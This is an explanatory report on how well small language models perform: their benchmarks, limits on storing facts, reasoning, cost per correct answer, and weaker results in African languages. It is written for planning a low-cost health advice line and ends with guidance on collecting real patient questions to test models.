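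- **IFEval** gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. **IFBench** does the same with less familiar instructions. Neither has a fixed guessing score, because a reply can meet an instruction by accident.
- **Humanity's Last Exam** has 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. About a quarter are multiple choice with at least five options, so guessing earns at most 5%.
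- **AA-Omniscience** tests recall of facts. It adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so a model that declined every question would score zero.

*Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (Cersosimo, 2026) reports a test close to what a health line might need. Its 1,085 multiple-choice items cover narrow jobs such as marking a message urgent or not urgent, picking out email addresses and naming a topic. The model had to reply with only one letter. Random guessing would score 33% to 36%, depending on which of the paper's two counts of options is right. Always answering "A", the most common correct answer, would score 38%.

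| Model | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 65% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 65% |
| StableLM Zephyr 3B | 54% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 43% |
| *Always answering "A"* | *38%* |
| OLMo2 1B | 34% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 32% |
| SmolLM2 135M | 30% |

The three weakest models did no better than guessing, although 92% to 99.9% of their replies had the right form, so a service that checked only the form would have accepted nearly all of them. Size is also a poor guide here, since a model of 1.5 billion parameters beat one of 3 billion by 13 points. The test items come from only 158 distinct question stems, so the test covers less than its length suggests. Even the best score under two billion parameters, 67%, is too low for deciding which patients need a nurse. Cersosimo later fine-tuned several of the models, and their scores rose considerably.

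### Scores by size

The next table compares small models with larger ones. Developers reported most of the scores themselves, in Liquid AI's announcement and in model cards, the pages where they describe a released model. The cards are *LFM2 700M*, which also covers the 350-million-parameter version, *LFM2.5 1.2B Thinking*, *Qwen3.5 4B*, and Meta's card for Llama 3.2 1B. Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model in November 2025, represents the largest models, and its successors score higher. The AIME scores for the Gemma models are from the 2026 competition, and the other AIME scores are from 2025.

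| Model | Parameters, billions | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | AIME | IFEval | IFBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Guessing* | | *10* | *25* | *0.1* | | |
| LFM2-350M | 0.35 | – | 27 | – | 65 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 | – | 27 | – | 60 | – |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | 1.2 | 50 | 38 | 32 | 88 | 45 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 | – | 63 | – | 97 | 73 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 | 60 | 43 | 38 | – | – |
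| Qwen3.5 4B | 4.7 | 79 | 76 | – | 90 | 59 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 | 69 | 59 | 43 | 90 | 45 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.7 | 83 | 82 | – | 92 | 65 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 85 | 84 | 89 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | – | 92 | 95 | – | – |

Within one family, scores rise steadily with size, as they do for the three Gemma 4 models. Across families, a smaller model can outscore a larger one. LFM3-1.7B has about a fifth of the parameters of Gemma 4 E4B but beats it on GPQA Diamond and, by a wide margin, on IFBench. It is still 13 points behind Qwen3.5 4B on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3.5 4B is a strong model to compare against, since the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it and Qwen3.5 9B as the most capable models under 15 billion parameters that accept images as well as text.

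Developers' scores should be treated with some caution. Alibaba reports 59 on IFBench for Qwen3.5 4B, while Liquid AI measured 38 for the same model. Their GPQA Diamond scores for it agree to within half a point, so the two companies probably ran IFBench with different settings. LFM3-1.7B still leads on IFBench if Alibaba's higher figure is used. Small differences on GPQA Diamond are not meaningful, because the test has so few questions that chance alone can move a score by about seven points either way.

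A 1.7-billion-parameter model can now also sometimes act as an agent. Liquid AI reports that its LFM3-1.7B completed 38% of the web-browser tasks in WebArena-Verified and fixed 43% of the real software faults in SWE-bench Verified. Earlier in 2026, Radovič and colleagues found that models under two billion parameters completed none of their phone errands when the models had to plan every step. The tasks differ, but that result may already be out of date for the newest small models. Liquid AI trained LFM3-1.7B for agent work and chose which test results to publish, so the model will probably do worse on jobs that Liquid AI did not have in mind.

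The GPQA and MMLU-Pro scores overstate small models' knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, where most questions are not multiple choice, LFM3-1.7B scored 7%, against 16% for Qwen3.5 9B and 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. That 7% is little evidence of knowledge, since the older LFM2 1.2B scored 6% despite doing no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, according to Opper's *LFM2 1.2B*, a listing of independent test results.

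### Why facts suffer most

A language model stores facts only in its parameters, and each unrelated fact needs its own space. For example, knowing the year a clinic opened does not help the model recall which drug the clinic stocks.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, measured how much space language models need to store facts. They generated biographies of millions of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer drawn at random from fixed lists. Because the details were random, the information in them could be calculated exactly. A city drawn from 200 carries log₂ 200 bits, or about 7.6, and a whole biography carries about 48. They trained models of various sizes on this text, then measured the probability each model gave to the right details. The probability given to the right city ranges from 1 in 200, if the model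 has stored nothing about it, to nearly 100%, if it has stored all 7.6 bits.

The total stored levelled off at about two bits per parameter, whatever the model's size. At that rate, LFM3-1.7B could store 3.4 billion bits, or roughly 425 megabytes, and a seven-billion-parameter model could store about four times as much. Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data instead and found about 3.6 bits per parameter (*How much do language models memorize?*), so the order of magnitude seems right.

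Real models hold much less of what a clinic needs, for two reasons. First, Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached two bits per parameter only after training on each biography about 1,000 times, and held roughly half as much after 100 times. A district's referral rules may appear on the web a handful of times, or never. Second, quantising a full model to 4 bits reduced its capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter, which suggests that the 4-bit files that fit on phones may lose rarely seen facts first.

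Liquid AI's results on AA-Omniscience show the lack of factual knowledge directly. The table below gives them as the number of right, wrong and missing answers per 100 questions.

| Model | Parameters, billions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 | 7 | 7 | 86 |
| MiniCPM5 2B | 2.5 | 9 | 14 | 77 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 | 9 | 42 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4.7 | 16 | 73 | 11 |
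| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 | 10 | 25 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.7 | 13 | 41 | 46 |

All of these models give few right answers, but some give far more wrong ones than others. LFM3-1.7B declines most questions and is right about half the time when it does answer. Qwen3.5 4B gives twice as many right answers, but also 73 invented or mistaken ones. A caller to the health line can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, so LFM3-1.7B would be the safer model despite having fewer facts. Developers can evidently train a small model to decline when it is unsure, which is far cheaper than giving it more facts.

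A service can also give the model the facts it needs, as the health line does with its guideline passages. Liquid AI reports that letting LFM3-1.7B search the web nearly doubled its score on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Reasoning takes less room

A model needs far fewer parameters to store a method than to store all the answers the method produces. The steps of long division, for example, work for every division problem, so a model that has learned them doesn't need to store each answer. Developers can therefore train a good deal of reasoning into a small model.

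A small model can also make up for its size by writing longer answers. Each extra token adds calculation, and the model can use its earlier tokens as notes, so it may get a sum right in ten steps that it gets wrong in one. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes a model that writes out its reasoning before each answer. The model scores 32% on AIME 2025, while Opper lists 3% for LFM2 1.2B, an earlier model of the same size. The newer model also solves 86% of the school problems in GSM8K and 88% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge, its gain was smaller but still large, from 26% to 50%. However, different testers measured the two models.

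A small model seems to have limited room for different skills, so training it in one can weaken another. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* describes how Liquid AI trained 25 versions of LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking for different skills, such as mathematics and tool use, and merged them into one model. When training in tool use made the model worse at mathematics, the developers merged in a version trained for mathematics to restore that skill.

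In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), Liu and colleagues greatly improved small models' results on competition mathematics. They had the models write many partial solutions to each problem, used a second model to score every step, and continued only from the best ones. On MATH-500, a one-billion-parameter Llama model using this method beat Llama 3.1 405B, which wrote each answer once. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the small model needed three billion parameters to beat it.

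The one-billion-parameter model relied on a second model to tell good steps from bad ones. Most of the scoring models that Liu and colleagues tried had at least seven billion parameters, so the method needs a machine that could run a larger model anyway. Developers have built scoring models for mathematics, where software can check the final answer, but nobody can score advice about a rash in the same way.

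For *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, Xu and colleagues at the Chinese company Weibo spent about $7,800 on further training of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba, and needed no second model. Their model, VibeThinker-1.5B, scored 74% on AIME 2025, compared with 70% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. The $7,800 excludes what Alibaba had already spent on the original model.

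VibeThinker-1.5B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, far below DeepSeek R1, and its developers recommend it for competition mathematics and programming puzzles. Gemma 4 12B has a similar AIME score, 78% on the 2026 problems, but gets 79% on GPQA Diamond. Training brought the smaller model level with the larger one in mathematics but left it 32 points behind in science. Mathematics problems contain nearly all the information needed to solve them, unlike most questions to a health line.

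Long answers also take a lot of time and energy on cheap hardware. If a problem takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a phone that writes 10 tokens a second needs 17 minutes. At the 3 to 5 joules per token that researchers measured on a Raspberry Pi, the answer would use 8 to 14 watt-hours, around half or more of a budget phone's battery. The same reasoning on GPT-6 Luna would cost half a cent, about 28 times the health line's usual price per question. Gundlach and colleagues found that, across the whole market, the price of a given score fell steeply, but the cost of running a complete benchmark stayed level or rose because newer models write more.

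### What goes wrong in a working application

Benchmarks rarely show how a small model behaves inside an app. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) documents the development of Palabrita, an Android word-guessing game, over five days in April 2026. The game ran Qwen3 0.6B on phones with at least 2 GB of memory, and Gemma 4 E2B on phones with at least 8 GB. At first, the model had to invent a complete puzzle and write it in JSON, a strict text format that other programs can read. Each puzzle needed a word of a set length, its category, a difficulty rating and five hints.

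In most early attempts, the model wrapped the JSON in extra formatting marks that the program could not read. Telling the model to leave them out cut this to 20% to 30% of attempts. When the prompt asked for hints in Portuguese, Qwen3 0.6B sometimes also translated the field names, which had to be in English for the program to read them. Oliveira wrote five repair steps, the last of which ignored the field names and guessed each field from its contents. That step recovered 15% to 20% of the replies that the program could eventually use.

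Instructions about content failed more often. Between 30% and 50% of early words had the wrong number of letters. The model processes text as tokens, and a six-letter word such as "estufa" may be one or two of them, so it has no direct access to the letters. Stern wording and a worked example of a rejected word reduced the error rate to between 10% and 15%. The model also slipped into English, but less often after the prompt asked for "Brazilian Portuguese" instead of the code "pt".

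Quality also fell during long conversations. In about 15 informal sessions, Qwen3 0.6B began to repeat itself after about three puzzles and Gemma 4 E2B after five to seven, so Oliveira started a new conversation every five puzzles. Liquid AI's tests suggest a similar problem with long documents. On RULER, which tests whether a model can retrieve items hidden in long text, LFM3-1.7B scored 66% at 128,000 tokens, half its maximum input, and Qwen3.5 4B scored 85%. A health line that keeps each question separate avoids most of this problem.

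The remedy that worked best was asking the model for fewer fields, and Oliveira explains why. If each field has an 85% chance of being right and errors are independent, a reply with seven fields is entirely right 32% of the time (0.85⁷), and a reply with two fields is entirely right 72% of the time (0.85²). The finished game takes its words from a prepared list, asks the model for only three short hints, and shows stock hints if the model fails.

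These rough frequencies come from one developer's experience with one game. The developer also used software that did not force valid output. Some programs for running models locally, including the widely used llama.cpp, can block any token that would break the required format. This would have prevented the broken JSON but not the wrong words. For the health line, the same approach would mean asking the small model to choose one of ten topics and letting ordinary software do the rest. That software could send a fixed message, such as the clinic's telephone number, whenever the model's reply was unusable.

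### How fast the size needed has fallen

The World Bank reports that matching the first ChatGPT took 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, which works out to a drop of about 12-fold a year. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 gives the same two sizes for the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2025) estimates from a larger set of open models that the size needed for a given ability halves about every three and a half months, or falls nearly 11-fold a year.

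The number of parameters needed to reach a given score has continued to fall below ten billion. In July 2025 Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 81% on MMLU-Pro. In March 2026 Qwen3.5 4B came within two points of that with 4.7 billion parameters, about a sixth as many. The newer model needs much less memory, but it does more arithmetic for each token because the older one uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time.

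Models just above two billion parameters have scored higher without getting larger. According to Google, the E2B version of Gemma 3n scored 40.5% on MMLU-Pro and 25% on GPQA Diamond, the latter no better than guessing. Less than a year later, its successor, Gemma 4 E2B, scored 60% and 43%. Below two billion, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking almost matched the MMLU-Pro score of Gemma 3n E4B, which uses more than three times as many parameters in its main calculation. Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B then beat the company's 2.6-billion-parameter model by six points on GPQA Diamond.

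Factual recall shows no comparable improvement. LFM3-1.7B gave slightly fewer right answers on AA-Omniscience than the larger LFM2.5-2.6B, although it also attempted far fewer questions. Scores on MMLU, which depends more on recall than MMLU-Pro does, have hardly changed for models of this size. Alibaba reported 60.9% for Qwen2.5 1.5B in September 2024, and Google reported 60.1% for the somewhat larger Gemma 3n E2B in 2025. The two tests used different settings, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own, but a fixed storage limit of a few bits per parameter would produce such a plateau.

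General-purpose models also seem to be of little use below a certain size. LFM2-350M scores 27% on GPQA Diamond and solves 30% of the GSM8K school problems. In Cersosimo's test, both SmolLM2 models under 400 million parameters did no better than guessing. New training methods could raise these scores, as they have for larger models.

All these comparisons use public benchmarks, so they probably overstate the progress. The questions circulate on the web and can end up in training text, and developers have an incentive to train for tests that buyers look at. A health service should expect smaller gains on its own messages than on the benchmarks.

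### The cost of a correct answer

A cheap model that is often wrong can cost more than an expensive one that is usually right. Dividing by the success rate puts the two on the same scale:

cost per correct answer = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Erol and colleagues (2025) call this the cost-of-pass. Gundlach and colleagues cite their finding that it fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2 a year on AIME 2024.

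Suppose a small model costs $0.0001 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while a large one costs $0.005 and succeeds 90% of the time. The small model then costs $0.0002 per correct answer and the large one $0.0056, or 28 times as much. This assumes that the service can detect wrong answers for free, as it can when software does the checking. Palabrita, for example, counted the letters in a word and asked again when the check failed, averaging 2.5 attempts per puzzle.

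If a person has to check every answer, the checking cost applies to each attempt:

cost per correct answer = (cost per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

If a check costs $0.05, or 90 seconds of work for someone paid $2 an hour, the small model costs $0.0501 ÷ 0.5, or about 10 cents, and the large one $0.055 ÷ 0.9, or about 6 cents. The two models cost the same when a check costs 0.6 cents, or 11 seconds of that person's time. Hardly anyone can check medical advice that quickly, although a glance may be enough to confirm a topic label.

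Often nobody checks, and the wrong answer reaches the caller. The expected cost of a question is then

cost per question = cost per attempt + (1 − success rate) × harm of a wrong answer

The larger of the same two models is cheaper overall when a wrong answer causes more than about 1.2 cents of harm on average ($0.0049 ÷ 0.4). A misfiled message may cause less harm than that, but a wrong dose for a child causes far more.

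| Situation | Small model ($0.0001, 50%) | Large model ($0.005, 90%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software checks for nothing, per correct answer | $0.0002 | $0.0056 |
| A person checks at $0.05, per correct answer | $0.10 | $0.06 |
| Nobody checks and a wrong answer does $0.10 of harm, per question | $0.050 | $0.015 |

Dividing by the success rate also hides whether failures are spread evenly across questions. A model that succeeds half the time on every question will usually succeed if the program asks again. Another model with the same success rate may always answer half the questions correctly and never the rest, and then half the callers get no correct answer however often the program retries. Missing facts cause the second pattern, so retrying helps much more with formatting errors than with questions about medicines.

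The comparison is closer at the health line's own prices than in this example. The owned computer and GPT-6 Luna each cost about 0.02 cents per question, while Gemini 4 Argon costs 0.72 cents. If staff check every answer at 5 cents, checking costs $15,000 a month, which makes the cost of either cheaper option negligible. If a model on the owned computer were right 80% of the time, each correct answer would cost 6.3 cents including checking, and Argon would have to be right at least 91% of the time to match that.

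Running a model on the owned computer costs about as much as using GPT-6 Luna, so whichever answers more questions correctly is cheaper per correct answer. To compete, a model under two billion parameters would have to match a hosted one on the line's own questions, and the computer has room for an 8-billion-parameter model anyway. The smallest models have a clearer advantage on a phone or an old laptop with no connection, where the alternative is usually no model.

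## Testing a model in the language its users speak

Nearly all the scores in the last section come from tests in English. A district whose patients text in Shona or Hausa needs to know how much of a model's ability carries over to those languages. Small models lose more of their ability than large ones do.

### Why small models lose more in languages with little text

A model's parameters have to serve every language it handles. A model that has learned long division can use it in any language whose number words it understands, but each language also needs parameters for its own vocabulary, grammar and spelling. Miranda and colleagues cite studies in which adding languages made a model worse at the ones it already had, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality. A 1.5-billion-parameter model has far less capacity for additional languages than one with 70 billion.

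Scarce training text adds to the problem. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) continued the training of existing open models on African languages, using three large text collections that hold about 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili, 0.5 billion of Hausa, 0.35 billion of Zulu and 0.32 billion of Igbo. The collections probably overlap, so the real amounts are probably smaller. By comparison, the largest models train on trillions of tokens. The project repeated the Igbo text four times to give it the same weight as English, but this added no new facts.

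Training data that mixes languages in proportion to the available text contains very little of the rare ones. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) describes a 125-million-parameter model for South Africa's languages, trained on 3.8 billion tokens. Afrikaans made up 65% of them and English 19%, leaving about 600 million for all the other languages combined.

Compression also seems to do the most harm to languages that are rare in the training data. Miranda and colleagues cite several studies in which multilingual performance fell as developers made models smaller. A likely reason is that quantisation rounds off small differences between parameters, and these languages depend on smaller differences than English does. A service should therefore test the compressed file that will run on its phones, because the full model may score higher.

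Communities with little text in their language often have little computing too. Miranda and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Ahia and others with naming this combination the "low-resource double bind". The lack of computing pushes these communities towards small models, which cope worst with a lack of text. Of the 21 countries with more than 100 living languages, 12 are low-income or lower-middle-income.

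### How much model size a scarce language costs

The best measurement of this effect is *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, October 2026), which poses the same school mathematics problems in 15 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Danish, Dutch, English, Estonian, French, German, Hindi, Icelandic, Italian, Japanese, Marathi, Russian and Ukrainian. It uses mathematics because the right answer does not change with the language, as it might for a question about medicine.

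The researchers started from 100 problem templates and used a program to change the names and numbers, generating 20 versions of each. That made 2,000 questions per language and 30,000 in all. Native speakers corrected machine-drafted translations and replaced the currencies, units and cultural references with local ones. The main analysis covers 35 open-weight models from nine families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran 11 of the models both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

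For each question they estimated the chance *p* of a right answer with an equation of this form:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = model size + web text + reasoning + distance from English + interactions + adjustments

The left side is the log-odds, which rise with *p* but have no upper limit. "Web text" is the number of pages in the language in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. "Distance" is how much the language's grammar differs from that of English, based on 103 features such as word order. The adjustments allow for some problems and languages being harder, and some models and model families being better, than the other terms predict. The interactions let the effect of one variable depend on another. For example, the effect of web text can depend on the size of the model.

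| Change | Effect on log-odds | A score of 50% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 times as many parameters | +1.77 | 85% |
| 7.3 times as many web pages in the language | +0.77 | 68% |
| Reasoning switched on | +0.67 | 66% |
| Grammar one standard deviation further from English | −0.25 | 44% |

Enevoldsen and colleagues calculate from this kind of estimate that doubling a model's parameters has about the same effect as training on 15 times as much web text. That figure seems to come from a version of the equation without reasoning, and the estimates in the table give about 11 times. Nobody can write 11 times as much Igbo in a year or two, but a planner can often choose a model twice as large.

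The study's other main result is that a 32-billion-parameter model in Marathi performs like a 10-billion-parameter model in English, so Marathi needs a model about three times as large. That ratio is too low for small models, because the study estimates that the effect of web text is about two and a half times as strong at one billion parameters as at 32 billion. Some of this interaction between web text and model size is an artefact, because large models already get nearly everything right in English and have little room to improve. When the researchers removed the models with high English scores, the interaction shrank by about a quarter to a third.

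The raw scores also suggest a larger penalty. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters scored 80% in Marathi, slightly less than the 3-billion version scored in English, despite being 24 times as large. Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters scored 87% in Marathi, the same as the 4-billion version scored in English, despite being nearly seven times as large.

The Qwen3 family shows how the gap closes with size. These are scores without reasoning:

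| Parameters, billions | English | Average of the other 14 languages | Worst language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 57% | 21% | 2% (Marathi) |
| 1.7 | 83% | 56% | 23% (Icelandic) |
| 4 | 93% | 80% | 57% (Icelandic) |
| 8 | 94% | 84% | 71% (Icelandic) |
| 14 | 97% | 89% | 81% (Icelandic) |
| 32 | 96% | 91% | 86% (Icelandic) |

Increasing a model's size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters adds 13 points to its score in English and 62 in Icelandic. An English test would therefore make the small model seem good value, even though an Icelandic clinic would find it useless. Reasoning narrows the gap but makes answers longer. It raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 23% to 42% in Icelandic and from 83% to 90% in English.

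Misinterpreting the question explains only part of the gap. The researchers checked whether each reply contained the right starting numbers, then the right intermediate results, then the right final answer, and the effect of web text grew at each step. The models also followed the required answer format less often in some languages, 77% of the time in Marathi compared with 94.5% in German. An app that depends on a fixed format could fail in the local language even when the model interprets the question correctly.

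The results agree with the multilingual scaling laws of 2025, formulas that relate a model's ability in many languages to its size. Miranda and colleagues cite two studies that found a power law, in which each doubling of size multiplies performance by a constant factor. In the October study, each doubling multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.6. This is also a power law, but that shape was built into the equation and not tested. Neither kind of work gives much reason to expect that small models will catch up in rare languages just by being newer.

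Larger models lost about as much as small ones on languages whose grammar is far from English. Grammatical distance is hard to interpret as a measure, because such languages also tend to need more tokens. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that a wider set of African languages needs on average 2.4 to 3.4 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokeniser.

The test covered school mathematics, which is a narrow skill, and none of its 15 languages is indigenous to sub-Saharan Africa. The equation could still give a rough forecast for a new language. When the researchers left one language out and predicted each model's score in it, their predictions were off by six points on average. The equation explained 92% of the differences in difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the differences in how well particular models did in particular languages. For example, Apertus-70B,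 a Swiss model, scored 23% in English, although the equation predicted 75%. A planner can therefore roughly estimate how hard Hausa will be for models, but has to test them to learn which ones handle it well.

### Small models built for African languages

A developer can reduce the competition between languages for room in a model by training on only a few. Lelapa AI's *InkubaLM* was an early attempt, in 2024. The 0.4-billion-parameter model covers Swahili, Yoruba, isiXhosa, Hausa and isiZulu, which together have about 364 million speakers. Lelapa AI also published the text collections used to build it, and said that InkubaLM was the smallest of the public models it compared and was trained on the least data. The company reported that in its own tests InkubaLM beat many larger models at judging whether a text was positive or negative, which is a much easier task than answering a message.

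MORENA is nearly four times as large. Vambo AI, a South African start-up, trained it from scratch with 1.5 billion parameters and published the weights. According to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026), the model covers Shona, Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu, Xhosa, Kinyarwanda, Setswana, Afrikaans, Ndebele and Nigerian Pidgin, plus English and French. News coverage since late September, such as Udinmwen's *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals* (2026), has focused on its wins over models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

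Those wins are mostly on one measure, bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ of the probability the model gave each actual token) ÷ bytes of text

A language model can be scored on how well it predicts text, with a lower score meaning it gave the actual text a higher probability. Dividing the score by the number of bytes instead of tokens makes models with different tokenisers comparable. *非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益* (葉, 2026) reports that MORENA scored 1.408 on African text, better than 25 other models, including a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that needs about 11 times as much computation for the same text. Part of the difference in computation comes from the tokeniser, since Gemma 3 needs 1.39 times as many tokens as MORENA and Llama 3.2 needs 1.53 times as many.

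A model that predicts text well could write fluent Hausa but still be unable to answer questions about childhood fevers. The storage limits described in the previous section apply to MORENA as much as to any model of its size. Vambo AI itself recommends fine-tuning MORENA before use.

A fairer comparison is with Lugha-Llama-8B, which researchers at Princeton University adapted to African languages from Meta's Llama 3.1. MORENA predicted text better than Lugha-Llama-8B in 8 of the 12 languages, according to 葉. The version of MORENA that Vambo AI tuned for conversation also did better in the five languages that both models cover, with about a fifth as many parameters. These results come from MORENA's developers, and they would be impressive if outsiders repeated them.

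Vambo AI also released two smaller versions, and it reports that the larger of them beat every outside model in 11 languages. 葉 gives their sizes as 50 and 20 million parameters, which is probably ten times too low. According to the same article, the smallest version needs 58 times less computation per byte than Lugha-Llama-8B. Allowing for the difference in tokens, that fits a model of about 200 million parameters (8 billion × 1.53 ÷ 58).

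The company's co-founder, Isheanesu Misi, said that MORENA was over three times the size of the second-largest African language model, which is true if the second-largest is InkubaLM. But the page for Aura-1B, another model trained from scratch, lists 1.0 billion parameters and 21 African languages. Misi may have counted only models from African developers. Aura-1B would suit the health line badly because it accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time. The line's 800 tokens of input and 200 of output only just fit in English, and would not fit in a language that needs twice as many.

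### Translating instead of answering

Small models do best on African languages when translation is their only task. *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025) compares translation systems on five of these languages using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the word sequences in a machine translation match those in a human one. The table gives scores for translation from English, with the best of three results for Llama.

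| Into | NLLB-200, 0.6 billion | MADLAD-400, 7.2 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amharic | 18.4 | 10.5 | 1.4 |
| Hausa | 26.5 | 20.3 | 6.3 |
| Swahili | 42.0 | 44.8 | 22.9 |
| Yoruba | 10.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Zulu | 19.6 | 12.2 | 1.0 |

NLLB-200, from Meta, and MADLAD-400, from Google, are dedicated translation models, while Llama 3.1 is a general model. The smallest of the three scored highest in four of the five languages and came close in Swahili. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so newer general models may do better, but they would have to improve a lot to close a gap like the one in Zulu, 19.6 to 1.0. BLEU scores are not comparable across languages, so the table does not show that NLLB translates Swahili four times as well as Yoruba.

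Tether, the company behind the USDT cryptocurrency, released translation models in September 2026 that cover 19 African languages and run offline on phones and laptops. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Tether Releases Open Offline Translation Models for 19 African Languages* that the models come with peer-reviewed benchmarks. Anyone considering them can judge them better by checking the score for the language they need rather than the average, and by running NLLB-200 on the same sentences as a free baseline.

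A clinic could use a translation model to turn a patient's question into English, have an English model answer it, and translate the answer back. This lets a small model work in its best language, but each step can go wrong. If each translation preserves the meaning 90% of the time and the English model is right 80% of the time, the patient gets a right answer about 65% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). Asking the model directly in the local language is better if it is right more often than that.

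### Larger and hosted models

A large general model can still do poorly in African languages if it has seen little text in them. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B averaged 5.5% across ten languages on AfriMGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in African languages. Further training on those languages raised the average to 7.4%, which is still close to useless.

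AfriMGSM belongs to IrokoBench, a widely used group of tests for African languages. The other two are AfriMMLU, which has multiple-choice knowledge questions, and AfriXNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Princeton's *Lugha-Llama* reports that the Lugha-Llama models beat all others of similar size on these three tests and on AfriQA, a question-answering test, though the models' makers ran the tests here too. Adding English educational text to the training improved AfriMMLU scores, and adding English mathematics text improved AfriMGSM scores, so some knowledge carries over from one language to another.

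There is little evidence on the hosted models that a service could buy today. *AfriqueLLM* ranks open models below proprietary ones in African languages. GSMA wrote in April 2026 that frontier models are about 30 points less accurate in African languages than in major world languages, but it named no model or test. It was introducing a tool that identifies the language of a text, so the figure may refer only to that task. Frontier models have also improved since April.

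Companies sometimes report better results with their own customers. Daily News' *Econet Ai boosts Yamurai capabilities, launches Shona 2.0 model* (2026) reports that a subsidiary of the Zimbabwean mobile operator Econet says its Shona model can understand and answer 80% of customer queries, on a par with international languages. Econet produced this figure itself, and questions to a phone company are mostly about a few topics, so it is little guide to how well a Shona health line would work.

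The gap in the evidence matters less because hosted models are cheap to test. At the health line's usual length, asking the same 200 questions in English and the local language would cost about 7 cents on GPT-6 Luna and $7 on GPT-6 Astra. If the local language used three times as many tokens, the test would still cost under $15 on Astra. Most of the expense is in finding good questions and people to judge the answers.

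### Collecting questions and judging the answers

The test should use real questions from patients, which could come from nurses' notebooks, an existing telephone line or messages to a local radio programme. The collector should remove names and keep everything else, including misspellings, missing accents, abbreviations and messages that contain three questions, because patients' questions seldom look like those in a benchmark.

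Enevoldsen and colleagues found that the number of distinct problems in a test mattered much more than the number of versions of each problem. Going from 10 to 20 versions cut the uncertainty in a score by only 3%. Ten problems were enough to rank the models nearly correctly, but left each score uncertain by about seven points either way. Adding a single problem from a new language made their forecasts for that language worse than using none.

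Two hundred distinct questions are a reasonable start for the health line. If a model gets 80% of them right, its true accuracy is probably between about 74% and 86%.

Each question also needs an English version written by someone who speaks both languages. *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a set of 7,500 culture questions in 15 African languages, pairs its questions with English versions in this way. Enevoldsen and colleagues compared machine-translated Icelandic problems with versions corrected by native speakers, and the models' average scores differed by more than the one-point tolerance the researchers had set.

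The pairs help to separate a language problem from a knowledge problem. Suppose a model gives these results on the 200 pairs:

| | Right in English | Wrong in English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Right in the local language** | 128 | 8 |
| **Wrong in the local language** | 36 | 28 |

The model scores 82% in English and 68% in Shona. A translation step or a model built for Shona could help with the 36 questions it got right only in English. The 28 it got wrong in both languages would probably need better guideline passages or a more capable model, and more Shona text would not fix them.

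Two native speakers should grade every answer separately, without knowing which model wrote it, and someone with medical training should check the facts. The graders can mark whether the advice is correct, whether a patient would understand it, whether it is in the right language, and whether it could hurt someone. If the software expects a fixed format, the test should count replies that break it as failures. Testing two models in two languages on 200 questions produces 800 answers. If each grader spends a minute per answer, grading takes about 27 hours in total. At $2 an hour that costs $53, roughly the same as a month of GPT-6 Luna, though a nurse's time would cost more.

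### Speech and mixed languages

A service that takes voice messages needs a second round of testing, because the speech recognition program can make mistakes before the question reaches the language model. The simplest way is to have patients of different ages record 50 to 100 of the questions on ordinary phones, with clinic or market noise in the background. Someone then types out what they said. Running the model on both the typed version and the program's transcript shows how much speech recognition errors reduce its accuracy. If the program captures the meaning 85% of the time and the model answers 68% of typed questions correctly, the caller gets a right answer about 58% of the time.

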